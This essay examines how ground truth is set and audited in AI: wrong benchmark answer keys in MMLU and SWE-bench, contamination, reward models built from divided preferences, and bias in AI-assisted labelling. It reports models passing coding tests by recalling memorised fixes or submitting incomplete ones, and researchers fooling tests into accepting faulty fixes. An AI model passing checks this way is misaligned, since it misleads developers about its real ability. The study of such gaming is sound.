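The researchers tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models to predict whether a person would be arrested again. One used age and the number of earlier arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The researchers had no record of who had actually reoffended, so they simulated reoffending with a formula that let them vary the effect of the district.

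Under this formula, a 30-year-old with two earlier arrests has a 43% chance of reoffending if the latest arrest was outside a heavily policed district. If it was inside one, the same person's chance is 31% with a district effect of −0.5 and 55% with an effect of +0.5. The model without the district predicted the simulated crimes better whenever the effect was negative, and the model with it did better only when the effect was sufficiently positive. The county can't use the experiment to choose between the models, because the choice depends on the district effect, which the arrest records don't contain.

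The same paper has stronger evidence from healthcare, where a measure of illness was available. The researchers used an artificial copy of the hospital data in which Obermeyer and colleagues had found that spending understated Black patients' needs. They compared two models that predicted spending, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past costs, age, sex and race. Whatever the size of the care programme, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic illnesses, and it also selected more Black patients. The extra inputs had mostly helped the larger model predict who would be expensive.

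### Better by whose measure?

Scaling laws have encouraged AI companies to collect ever more data. In one widely used version, quoted by Subramanyam and colleagues, ten times as much text cuts the data-dependent part of the loss by almost half. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (Diaz and Madaio, 2024) objects that a curve like this shows improvement only on the measure someone chose to plot. Improvement on that measure doesn't establish that the model is getting better for the people who use it, and people may disagree about whether it is.

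Diaz and Madaio argue that the larger a test dataset is, the greater the risk that a single score will misrepresent what some group wants. A test score depends on whose data is in the test, and as the dataset grows, it includes more groups of people, some of whom want incompatible things from a model. This goes further than the familiar complaint that a system works less well for some groups. When speech recognition makes more mistakes with some accents, for example, everyone still wants an accurate transcript. Diaz and Madaio are interested in cases where a change that one group considers an improvement is a mistake to another group.

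Suppose a moderation model serves a country where 90% of people consider a certain joke acceptable. If it leaves the joke up, 90% of users agree with the decision. The company then expands to a second country of the same size, where 90% consider the joke offensive. Half of all users will now disagree with any single answer the model gives. Collecting more labels would measure this split more precisely but wouldn't reduce the disagreement.

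The first and third steps are well supported, but the argument has two weaknesses. First, the conflict over the joke comes from serving both countries, not from the size of the dataset. A company that used a small dataset from only one of them would still face the conflict without knowing it. Second, a model can give different answers to different users. If it can take account of the country, it can satisfy 90% of users in both, and it needs data from both to learn how. These are reasons not to collect less data, but they don't justify using a single score.

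Diaz and Madaio also cite cases where larger systems did worse. Researchers found in 2021 that larger language models gave less truthful answers to certain questions. In 2024, others found that image models trained on a larger dataset were more likely to label Black people's faces as criminals. These findings show that a problem can get worse even as the loss falls. But they come from particular systems, most of them now far out of date, and don't establish a general rule.

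The paper's broader suggestion, that models may not keep improving as datasets grow, has held up poorly in the two years since it came out. In 2025 and 2026, AI models became much better at mathematics, programming and many other kinds of work. Larger datasets were only part of the cause, since developers also improved their training methods, but anyone who took the title to predict that progress would stall was wrong.

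Diaz and Madaio's narrower claim, that progress may not reach everyone, has held up better. Many of the clearest gains came on tasks where people agree about what counts as success. Whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests doesn't depend on the user's country. Gains on these tasks are weak evidence of progress on questions where people's standards conflict. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study of Arabic comments, GPT-5.6 Terra scored barely higher than a much smaller model trained for the task, and it disagreed with the annotators about religious advice. One study of three dialects isn't conclusive, but greater general ability clearly hadn't removed the disagreement.

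As a better test, Diaz and Madaio suggest drawing a separate scaling curve for each community, using a measure that the community helped to choose. Suppose a new model raises satisfaction from 70% to 80% among nine-tenths of its users and lowers it from 70% to 50% among the rest. Overall satisfaction rises from 70% to 77%, so on a single curve the new model looks like an improvement for everyone.

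## Do test scores mean anything when the answer key is wrong?

Progress in AI is easiest to measure in mathematics, programming and exam subjects, where people mostly agree on what counts as success. Developers measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Each benchmark has an answer key, made up of stored answers or automatic tests used to grade models. If the key is wrong, a model loses marks for correct answers and may gain them for mistakes.

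### What audits find

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), the best-known early audit, covered ten test sets of images, text and sound. Software picked out labels that trained models confidently contradicted, and crowd workers who checked them judged about half to be wrong. From this the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6% in the part of ImageNet used for testing.

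Those test sets are now mainly of historical interest, but later benchmarks have the same problem. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students collected from free websites. On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published an audit of part of it. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 of the questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the one in the key.

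An earlier expert review had already found 34 of those 69 keys to be wrong. Yue and Vance found errors in another 29 and could not settle the remaining six. The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. One question is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. But GDP counts only what a country produces, so it stays the same. The purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports. All 12 models answered correctly and were marked wrong.

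The 63 wrong keys are about 1.2% of the 5,406 questions, but the true share is probably higher. The method finds a wrong key only if all 12 models reject it, so it misses the error if even one model makes the same mistake as the key. The earlier review had corrected 85 wrong keys among these questions, and the method caught only 34 of them. Adding the 51 it missed brings the total to 114, or 2.1%. If the method catches only 40% of wrong keys across all the questions, as it did with those 85, the true figure is closer to 3%.

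The earlier review, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), put the share of faulty questions at 6.49%, but it also counted unclear questions and those with more than one right answer. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives an example from MMLU in which options C and D are two names for the same logical fallacy. All 120 responses the researchers collected chose C or D, but the key accepts only one of them. In a mathematics question from another benchmark, the answer in the original solution is 6, but the key lists 12. The program that prepared the key had taken the last number in a box, but that number was part of the notation.

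Agreement among models can help find suspicious answer keys, but it can't prove them wrong, because models share mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, against 26–27% by chance. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each medical question. On three benchmarks, 13–22% of the unanimous answers were wrong according to the key, and on a harder benchmark for experts, 79% were. Some of those keys may be wrong, but a doctor would need to check them to find out which.

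Software can also report errors that don't exist. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) used official Taiwanese exam questions, some of them repeated from year to year. A program found 27 sets of repeated questions whose official answers seemed to conflict, but the researchers found only two real conflicts among them. In 14 sets the wording was the same but the picture was different, and in nine the answers differed only in spacing or punctuation. Finding so few real conflicts is a good sign for the official keys, although comparing repeated questions can't reveal an answer that is wrong in the same way every year.

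Answer keys are most often doubtful on the questions that models fail. *VQA v2* is a benchmark of questions about photographs, each answered by ten people. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) calls an official answer disputed if at most four of the ten gave it. Excluding yes-or-no and number questions, 34% of the official answers were disputed, compared with 79% on questions that every model failed. For one picture, the official answer is "dissecting worm", which two of the ten people gave. One model answered "examining specimen", which would satisfy most people but doesn't match the official answer.

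Even with a correct key, scores can be wrong if the scoring program misreads the model's answers. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark that accepted "$5" but marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" as wrong. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) used a fixed set of model outputs and changed only the rule for answers that the program couldn't read, which moved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points.

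### Random errors and copied errors

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 5% of the keys, chosen at random, are wrong. A model then gets a mark when it is right and the key is right, or when both are wrong. If *a* is the model's true accuracy and *e* is the share of wrong keys, then

score = *a* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*) × *e*

Model A is truly right 98% of the time and Model B 92%, so their scores are

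Model A: 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.932

Model B: 0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.878

Both scores are too low, but the better model still wins. The gap between them shrinks only from 6 points to 5.4.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 980 | 920 |
| Marks lost | 68 | 122 |
| Marks lost on correct answers | 49 | 46 |

The last two rows show why wrong keys become a bigger problem as models improve. Errors in the key account for fewer than half of the marks that Model B loses, but for 49 of the 68 that Model A loses. A developer who reads Model A's "failures" to see what it still can't do will mostly find correct answers. A perfect model would score 95%, so progress would seem to stall just below that.

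Now add Model C, which reproduces all of the key's mistakes and gets 97% of the other questions right. Its score is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.972

Model C beats Model A by four points, although it is right only about 92% of the time and makes nearly four times as many mistakes. The X-ray company had the same problem: its model had learned its radiologists' errors and beat a flawless model on a test that contained them. A language model can learn a key's mistakes from the website the key came from, or from seeing the benchmark during training, which researchers call contamination. If we know that 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, any score above 95% is a sign that the model has learned some of those mistakes.

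### SWE-bench

Programming seems easy to mark, since code either works or it doesn't. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is an issue, such as a bug report, that a programmer has already resolved. A model gets the issue's description and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. Two sets of automatic tests then check the result. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works. The model is not shown the tests, and its fix must pass all of them.

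The tests produce the same result nearly every time, so they are reliable. Their validity is less certain, because programmers wrote them to check one particular fix, not every fix that would work. OpenAI recognized this early on, and in 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon quoted scores on it whenever they released a model.

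By early 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

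| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the task doesn't require | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task, the model has to add support for Python's type hints to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", the name the original programmer chose. That name appears nowhere in the task, so a model that solves the problem but gives the function a different name will fail. In another task, the description covers one bug in a mathematical function, but the original programmer fixed three at once and the tests check all three.

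The 59.4% is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, but o3 solved those consistently, so their tests evidently accept working code, though they might also accept faulty code.

OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was contamination. The issues and their fixes are public, and companies train models on public code. For at least some tasks, every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't mention. GPT-5.2 added it, and its written reasoning included the detail that the parameter was introduced around version 4.1 of the software.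 A programmer who didn't know the project's history would have failed this task, so GPT-5.2 is a real example of Model C.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks. Others also switched. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organization, explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it moved its public dashboard to Pro to get a clearer signal.

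The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how a program flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Engineers, five per task, also reviewed the flagged tasks and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it.

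The faults were much the same as before, because Pro's tasks also came from the histories of real projects. Contributors often agree on the details of a fix in long discussions, and a short description of the issue leaves those details out. The audit may have missed some faults, since the engineers reviewed only the tasks that the program had flagged.

Some of Pro's tests had the opposite fault and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Wrong keys can therefore raise scores as well as lower them. If all the broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, but the best one reached 80.3%. It must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether by submitting incomplete fixes, guessing the hidden requirements or recalling solutions from memory.

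### The timing of OpenAI's audits

The July audit came out the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6. Willison (2026), in *GPT-5.6*, pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of OpenAI's new models, had scored 64.6%. He suggested that the gap might explain why OpenAI criticized the benchmark when it did. The Decoder had raised a similar suspicion in February, noting that a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better.

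The suspicion is reasonable, but a company can have a selfish motive for publishing a true finding. Any programmer can check that the function name "get_annotation" appears in the tests but not in the task. OpenAI had itself recommended Pro, so the audit was embarrassing for the company as well as convenient.

The 30% figure is harder to check. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published its findings in both audits but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone could compare Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an "audit trail", including the tests' unstated requirements, what the developers did about leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

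If Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had done equally well on the sound 70% of tasks, Fable 5's whole 15.4-point lead would have to come from the broken 30%. Its pass rate on those tasks would then have to be about 51 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's (15.4 / 0.30). A gap that large is possible if Fable 5 had memorized many more fixes, but it seems unlikely. The audit is therefore a good reason to doubt the 80% figure, but a weaker reason to doubt that Fable 5 was ahead.

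### When rankings survive

Defenders of imperfect benchmarks argue that people mostly use them to find out which model is better, and that errors in the answer key seldom change the ranking. The best-known evidence is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). Researchers had competed on the same ImageNet photographs for years, and many suspected that the winning models had become good at those photographs and little else. Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in almost the same order.

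This is strong evidence that the competition had produced real progress, but it is less reassuring about wrong labels. Crowd workers checked the new photographs in much the same way as the old ones, so a mistake they tend to make could be in both sets.

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) go further and argue that developers comparing two models should spend their money on more items instead of cleaner labels. Suppose you can afford 600 labels from annotators who are each right 80% of the time. You could label 600 items once, or label 200 items three times and take the majority vote, which would be right about 90% of the time. Suppose also that the two models are truly right on 90% and 85% of items and disagree on 15%.

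| | Accuracy of the labels | Chance that the better model wins |
|---|---|---|
| 600 items, one label each | 80% | about 97% |
| 200 items, three labels each | 90% | about 93% |

The larger set of items gives a better comparison of the models, even though its labels are worse. Label errors narrow the measured gap between the models, but with three times as many items, luck affects the result much less. Dorner and Hardt prove that this holds in general for two models that answer yes-or-no questions, provided the label errors are random. The proof doesn't cover a model that has learned the errors, as Model C has.

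A recent audit of medical questions also supports the defence. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked the keys of 612 questions without seeing how other models had answered them, and found fault with 125. Removing those questions raised the scores of all 12 models in the study by two to three points but left their order unchanged, except that one of two tied models moved slightly ahead. The leading models had disagreed on 60 of the faulty questions. Claude judged that 39 of these were ambiguous or flawed and that 15 had a second answer that was just as good. It judged only four keys wrong and two out of date. Clinicians have yet to confirm these verdicts.

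The defence fails when the models' scores are close together. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from last to second place on one benchmark after researchers corrected the benchmark. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* points out that a three-point shift is often at least as large as the gap between the first model and the fifth. The leading models on a popular benchmark usually have close scores, and those are the models buyers want to compare.

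Errors in the answer key can distort the ranking of models when some models reproduce those errors more than others do. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image models reproduced ImageNet's wrong labels more often than smaller ones did. After correcting those labels, they found that the smaller models often did better on the affected images. The larger models had ranked higher partly because they had learned the labeling mistakes.

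Finally, a correct ranking doesn't help someone who needs to know how good a model is. OpenAI uses benchmark results when deciding whether a model is safe to release. If broken tests understate what a model can do, the company may release it with too few safeguards, even if the tests correctly rank it above last year's model.

### Correct answers to the wrong questions

Even with a fully correct answer key, MMLU would only test whether a model can pick the right option out of four. Auditing the key can't show whether a high score means that the model "understands" law or medicine. That depends on construct validity, which is whether the questions measure what they are meant to.

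Many benchmarks don't clearly define the construct they are meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The Decoder reports that 78% of them defined what they were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were vague or disputed, so only about four in ten benchmarks had a clear, accepted definition. Terms such as "reasoning" often had no definition, which makes it hard to judge whether a test of reasoning is a good one.

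A benchmark can also test the right ability but score it the wrong way. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The answers are hard to dispute. The top five models got 96% to 98% right when each answer counted separately. But the questions come in groups of four similar ones, and the average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across a group.

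Most of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four questions in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The 97% figure is enough for someone who checks every answer, but a business that wants to leave a model to work through a long series of steps needs to know how often it gets several in a row right.

Even a well-designed benchmark may not show how well a model will do a particular job. Suppose two models tie on an index that combines many benchmarks, but when a law firm tests both on contracts it has already finished, its lawyers grade one far higher.

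If two models tie across many benchmarks but differ widely on a firm's contracts, wrong answer keys are unlikely to be the reason. More likely, the benchmarks and the contracts test different things. A lawyer has to notice which clause in a long contract could cause trouble. A benchmark question with a stored answer seldom tests this, because whoever wrote it has already decided what matters.

The firm's own test would have limits too, because its ground truth is the lawyers' opinion of good work, which another firm might not share. And if the firm tries only a few dozen contracts, luck could account for part of the gap.

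## What counts as ground truth for today's language models?

Language models learn mostly from text that nobody has sorted into true and false. A law firm that tests a model on its own contracts, however, knows whose opinion counts as correct.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Every prediction has a right answer, the word the writer used, so in a narrow sense the text supplies its own ground truth. But that word shows only what someone wrote. If a forum post says the Moon landings were faked, pretraining pushes the model towards predicting "faked". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* contrasts pretraining with ordinary supervised learning, because no statement in the text carries a "true/false" label.

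Removing every falsehood from the text would not fully solve the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the observation that anyone with a model that produced only valid statements could use it to sort valid statements from invalid ones. Producing them is therefore at least as hard as sorting them. Under certain conditions, they prove that roughly

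share of false statements produced ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that rarely appears in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked one leading model of the time for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

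Developers introduce judgements of correctness later, when they train the model further on people's preferences, other models' evaluations, and answers that a program can check.

### Turning choices into scores

To collect preferences, a developer shows an annotator two answers to the same request and asks which is better. People can't compare every answer the model will ever give, so the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which *r* is an answer's score:

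probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If two answers, A and B, have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that an annotator prefers A. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that score highly.

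Annotators have compared two answers to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. If 60% of them preferred the short answer, a reward model trained on all their votes would score it about 0.41 points higher, because 1 / (1 + e^−0.41) ≈ 0.60. The gap would be the same whether everyone slightly preferred the short answer and sometimes chose the other, or 60% always wanted brevity and 40% always wanted detail. A language model trained to raise its score from this reward model would then learn to be brief with everyone. Many developers also take a majority vote before training, which turns the 60–40 split into a unanimous choice.

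The necklace example comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which examines why annotators disagree. The researchers used two datasets of about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs of answers, mostly to requests from real users. Annotators had diverging preferences on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting disagreements in which everyone's preference was slight. The researchers then sorted 50 of these disagreements from each dataset by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

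| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in a recipe written as a nonsense poem | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |

They conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements involved legitimate differences such as these rather than annotator mistakes. The percentages are rough, since the samples were small and the researchers' agreement about the causes was only moderate (a kappa of about 0.6). But people who want different lengths aren't making a mistake, and more careful annotation would not make them agree.

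The reward models' scores barely reflected these splits. One model predicted the score annotators would give each answer, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on which was better, and by 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Training on every vote instead of the majority vote didn't solve this. A leading public reward model gave the answer it scored higher a 76% chance of winning, even on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

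### Whose preferences, and between which answers?

A preference dataset works like an opinion survey, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out, so a narrow choice of annotators can bias the model. Some recent datasets draw on a much wider range of people, such as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Three to five of them compared each pair of answers, but the dataset's overall preference is the average of the three scores that agree most. If three annotators favour the first answer and two favour the second, the two have no effect on the result. This is a sensible way to remove careless scores, but it also removes the scores of a consistent minority.

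People can also choose only from the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests, each with several answers that reflected different values. For example, someone struggling with a loss might want a reply that draws on religious faith, or a secular one about giving it time. The researchers put the same requests to 21 language models.

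People's choices varied widely within every country, while the models' English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and individual self-expression. Those answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model produced four answers, as it might for a preference dataset, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. Religious users choosing among the answers in the other sets could not show what they wanted. Asking a model for four answers with "diverse values" raised the figure to 60%, so the models could write answers with traditional values but rarely did so by default.

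The researchers selected the answers people saw to bring out differences in values, so values may have affected people's choices more than they would in ordinary use. They also relied on an AI judge, a model that labeled which values the answers expressed. The judge was right 80% to 91% of the time on answers whose values were already known.

### What happens when people check machine-made labels

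AI judges are cheap and fast, so developers increasingly use them instead of hiring annotators. A common safeguard is to have a person review the judge's labels, which assumes that people can recognize wrong ones.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this on a task with definite answers. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Participants caught 82% of the garbled numbers and about 77% of those copied from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of the errors that could be found only by applying the task's written rules.

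People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than people who liked it, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Participants reported fewer errors when they had to supply the correct figure. Everyone saw a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have read the tables without one.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara did make that comparison, on a more subjective task, in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). Their 410 annotators labelled quotes from community conversations with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism" about vaccines. Some annotators worked alone, and others first saw labels suggested by a model. The researchers kept each label that at least three of five annotators chose.

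| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's measured performance (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The last two rows compare the unaided annotators with those who saw the suggestions as plain text. GPT-4's labels were the same throughout, so its apparent improvement came entirely from a change in the ground truth. Anyone using the assisted labels to study the community would also have concluded that residents cited data as a reason for their vaccine decisions almost five times as often as the unaided labels showed. The annotators felt more confident with the suggestions but didn't work any faster.

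The suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked, which would make some of the new labels better, but this is hard to tell on a subjective task. Either way, the assisted labels can't be used as an independent test of GPT-4, because GPT-4 helped produce them. Agreement between annotators also loses much of its value, because five people who see the same suggestion will tend to agree.

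Model suggestions also influence experts. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they could see its suggestions. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, tries to limit this effect by showing reviewers an AI judge's label but requiring them to choose their own from the full list instead of clicking "approve". Their choices then form a "trusted reference set" for testing AI judges. This precaution alone may not be enough, because the annotators in the vaccine study also had to choose labels themselves when the suggestions appeared as text, and they still followed most of the suggestions.

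### Can a model replace an annotator?

If people work without suggestions, their labels can show whether an AI judge is good enough to take over. The obvious measure is how often the judge matches the majority, but a single annotator wouldn't match the majority every time either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the model with individual people. Their test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

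1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, see whether the model's label or that annotator's label agrees better with the remaining annotators.
3. Work out how often the model does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the model.
4. Subtract an allowance from the annotator's figure, because people cost more. If the model's figure is still higher by more than chance would explain, the model wins.
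5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

If the model and one annotator do equally well on 70 of 100 items, the model does better on 14 and the annotator does better on 16, then the model does at least as well on 84% of items and the annotator on 86%. An allowance of 20 percentage points lowers the annotator's figure to 66%, and the model wins because its 84% is clearly higher. An allowance of 10 points lowers the annotator's figure only to 76%, and the model's lead of 8 points on 100 items could easily be due to chance.

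Calderon and colleagues let a model count as a replacement if it falls short of crowd workers by up to 10 points, skilled annotators by up to 15, or experts by up to 20. This makes sense as a judgement about cost, but a hospital would probably want a smaller allowance for experts than for crowd workers.

For nine of the ten datasets in their experiments, at least one of the six models passed, but often on only some of the aspects being judged. On photographs of skin lesions, models passed when judging colour but did poorly on shape. When judging emotional support for young LGBT people, all six models passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the other nine aspects.

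Newer models don't always pass either. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tried 18 models on 20 datasets with a revised test. The test replaces one person's label on each item with the model's and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small allowance. The models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%), or 95 (47%) with the best instructions for each model. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task.

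A pass shows that a model labels roughly as people do, but those labels may still be wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that for labels such as "benign" and "malignant", a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score in their original test. A model that shares the annotators' mistakes can therefore beat one that is right, as in the X-ray company's test.

Omar and colleagues reply that many tasks have no truth independent of human judgement, so that judgement defines the correct label. This is reasonable when the question is which of two summaries readers prefer, but it is a poor defence when a biopsy could settle a diagnosis. They acknowledge that even on matters of preference, a model can pass a test while ignoring a small group of annotators, and they suggest testing the model against each group separately.

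### How a model's output becomes ground truth

Once a model has replaced the annotators, other developers may train and test new models on its labels. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, traces how such output comes to be called ground truth. Some researchers use the term for the best available evidence about the world. Others use it for whatever labels people or programs assigned. The second use doesn't require anyone to check the labels against the world, so a model's labels qualify. There are often too many to check in detail, and Offenhuber argues that people trust them largely because they come from a major technology company.

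The same shift affects artificial data. When real brain scans of a rare tumour are scarce, researchers can add generated ones to the training set. Offenhuber observes that people then judge the data by how well the resulting model performs rather than by how faithfully the scans represent real brains. This can work well, and unrealistic images sometimes make a model more reliable. The approach is safe as long as the final test uses scans of real patients with confirmed diagnoses. If the test scans are artificial too, a high score may show only that the model has learned how another model depicts tumours.

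Machine labels can also be accurate if enough of them are checked against good human ones. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) studies systems in which a model labels only the items it is confident about. People label a separate sample, which shows how confident the model must be for its errors to be rare enough. The process then repeats on the remaining items.

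In one demonstration, the items formed two concentric rings, and the model could only draw straight lines. No straight line separates the rings, so labelling everything with one line would get half the items wrong. By labelling only the safe parts in each round, the system labelled nearly all the items with less than 1% error. But the human sample may have to be large, because in the researchers' analysis, halving the permitted error can require four times as many human labels. Like the Dawid–Skene algorithm, the researchers assume that every item has one true label, but they also assume that the human labellers never get it wrong.

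### Answers that a program can check

Some answers need no annotator at all. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, run code against automatic tests, or check a formal proof. Developers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a common version, the model attempts each problem several times and gets a reward of 1 for each attempt that passes and 0 for each that fails. The training method then compares every attempt with the rest:

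advantage = (reward − average reward) / spread of the rewards

If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the problem.

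This is the strongest case for objective ground truth in AI, because the result doesn't depend on who runs the check or, at least in mathematics, on anyone's values. Formal proofs are the strongest example. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to follow, a small program called the kernel checks every step. AI systems can now prove research results in Lean, and mathematicians can rely on the proofs without trusting the model that found them.

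Most checkers are much less exact than Lean. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checkers' errors. Programs that compare mathematics answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct ones, for instance because the key has "1/2" and the model wrote "0.5". In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Tests for code more often accept wrong answers. Researchers who set out to fool the tests got a faulty fix accepted on 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

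Random errors of this kind do little harm, as in ordinary training data. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. But another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Gupta and Joshi also warn that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the same family, Alibaba's Qwen.

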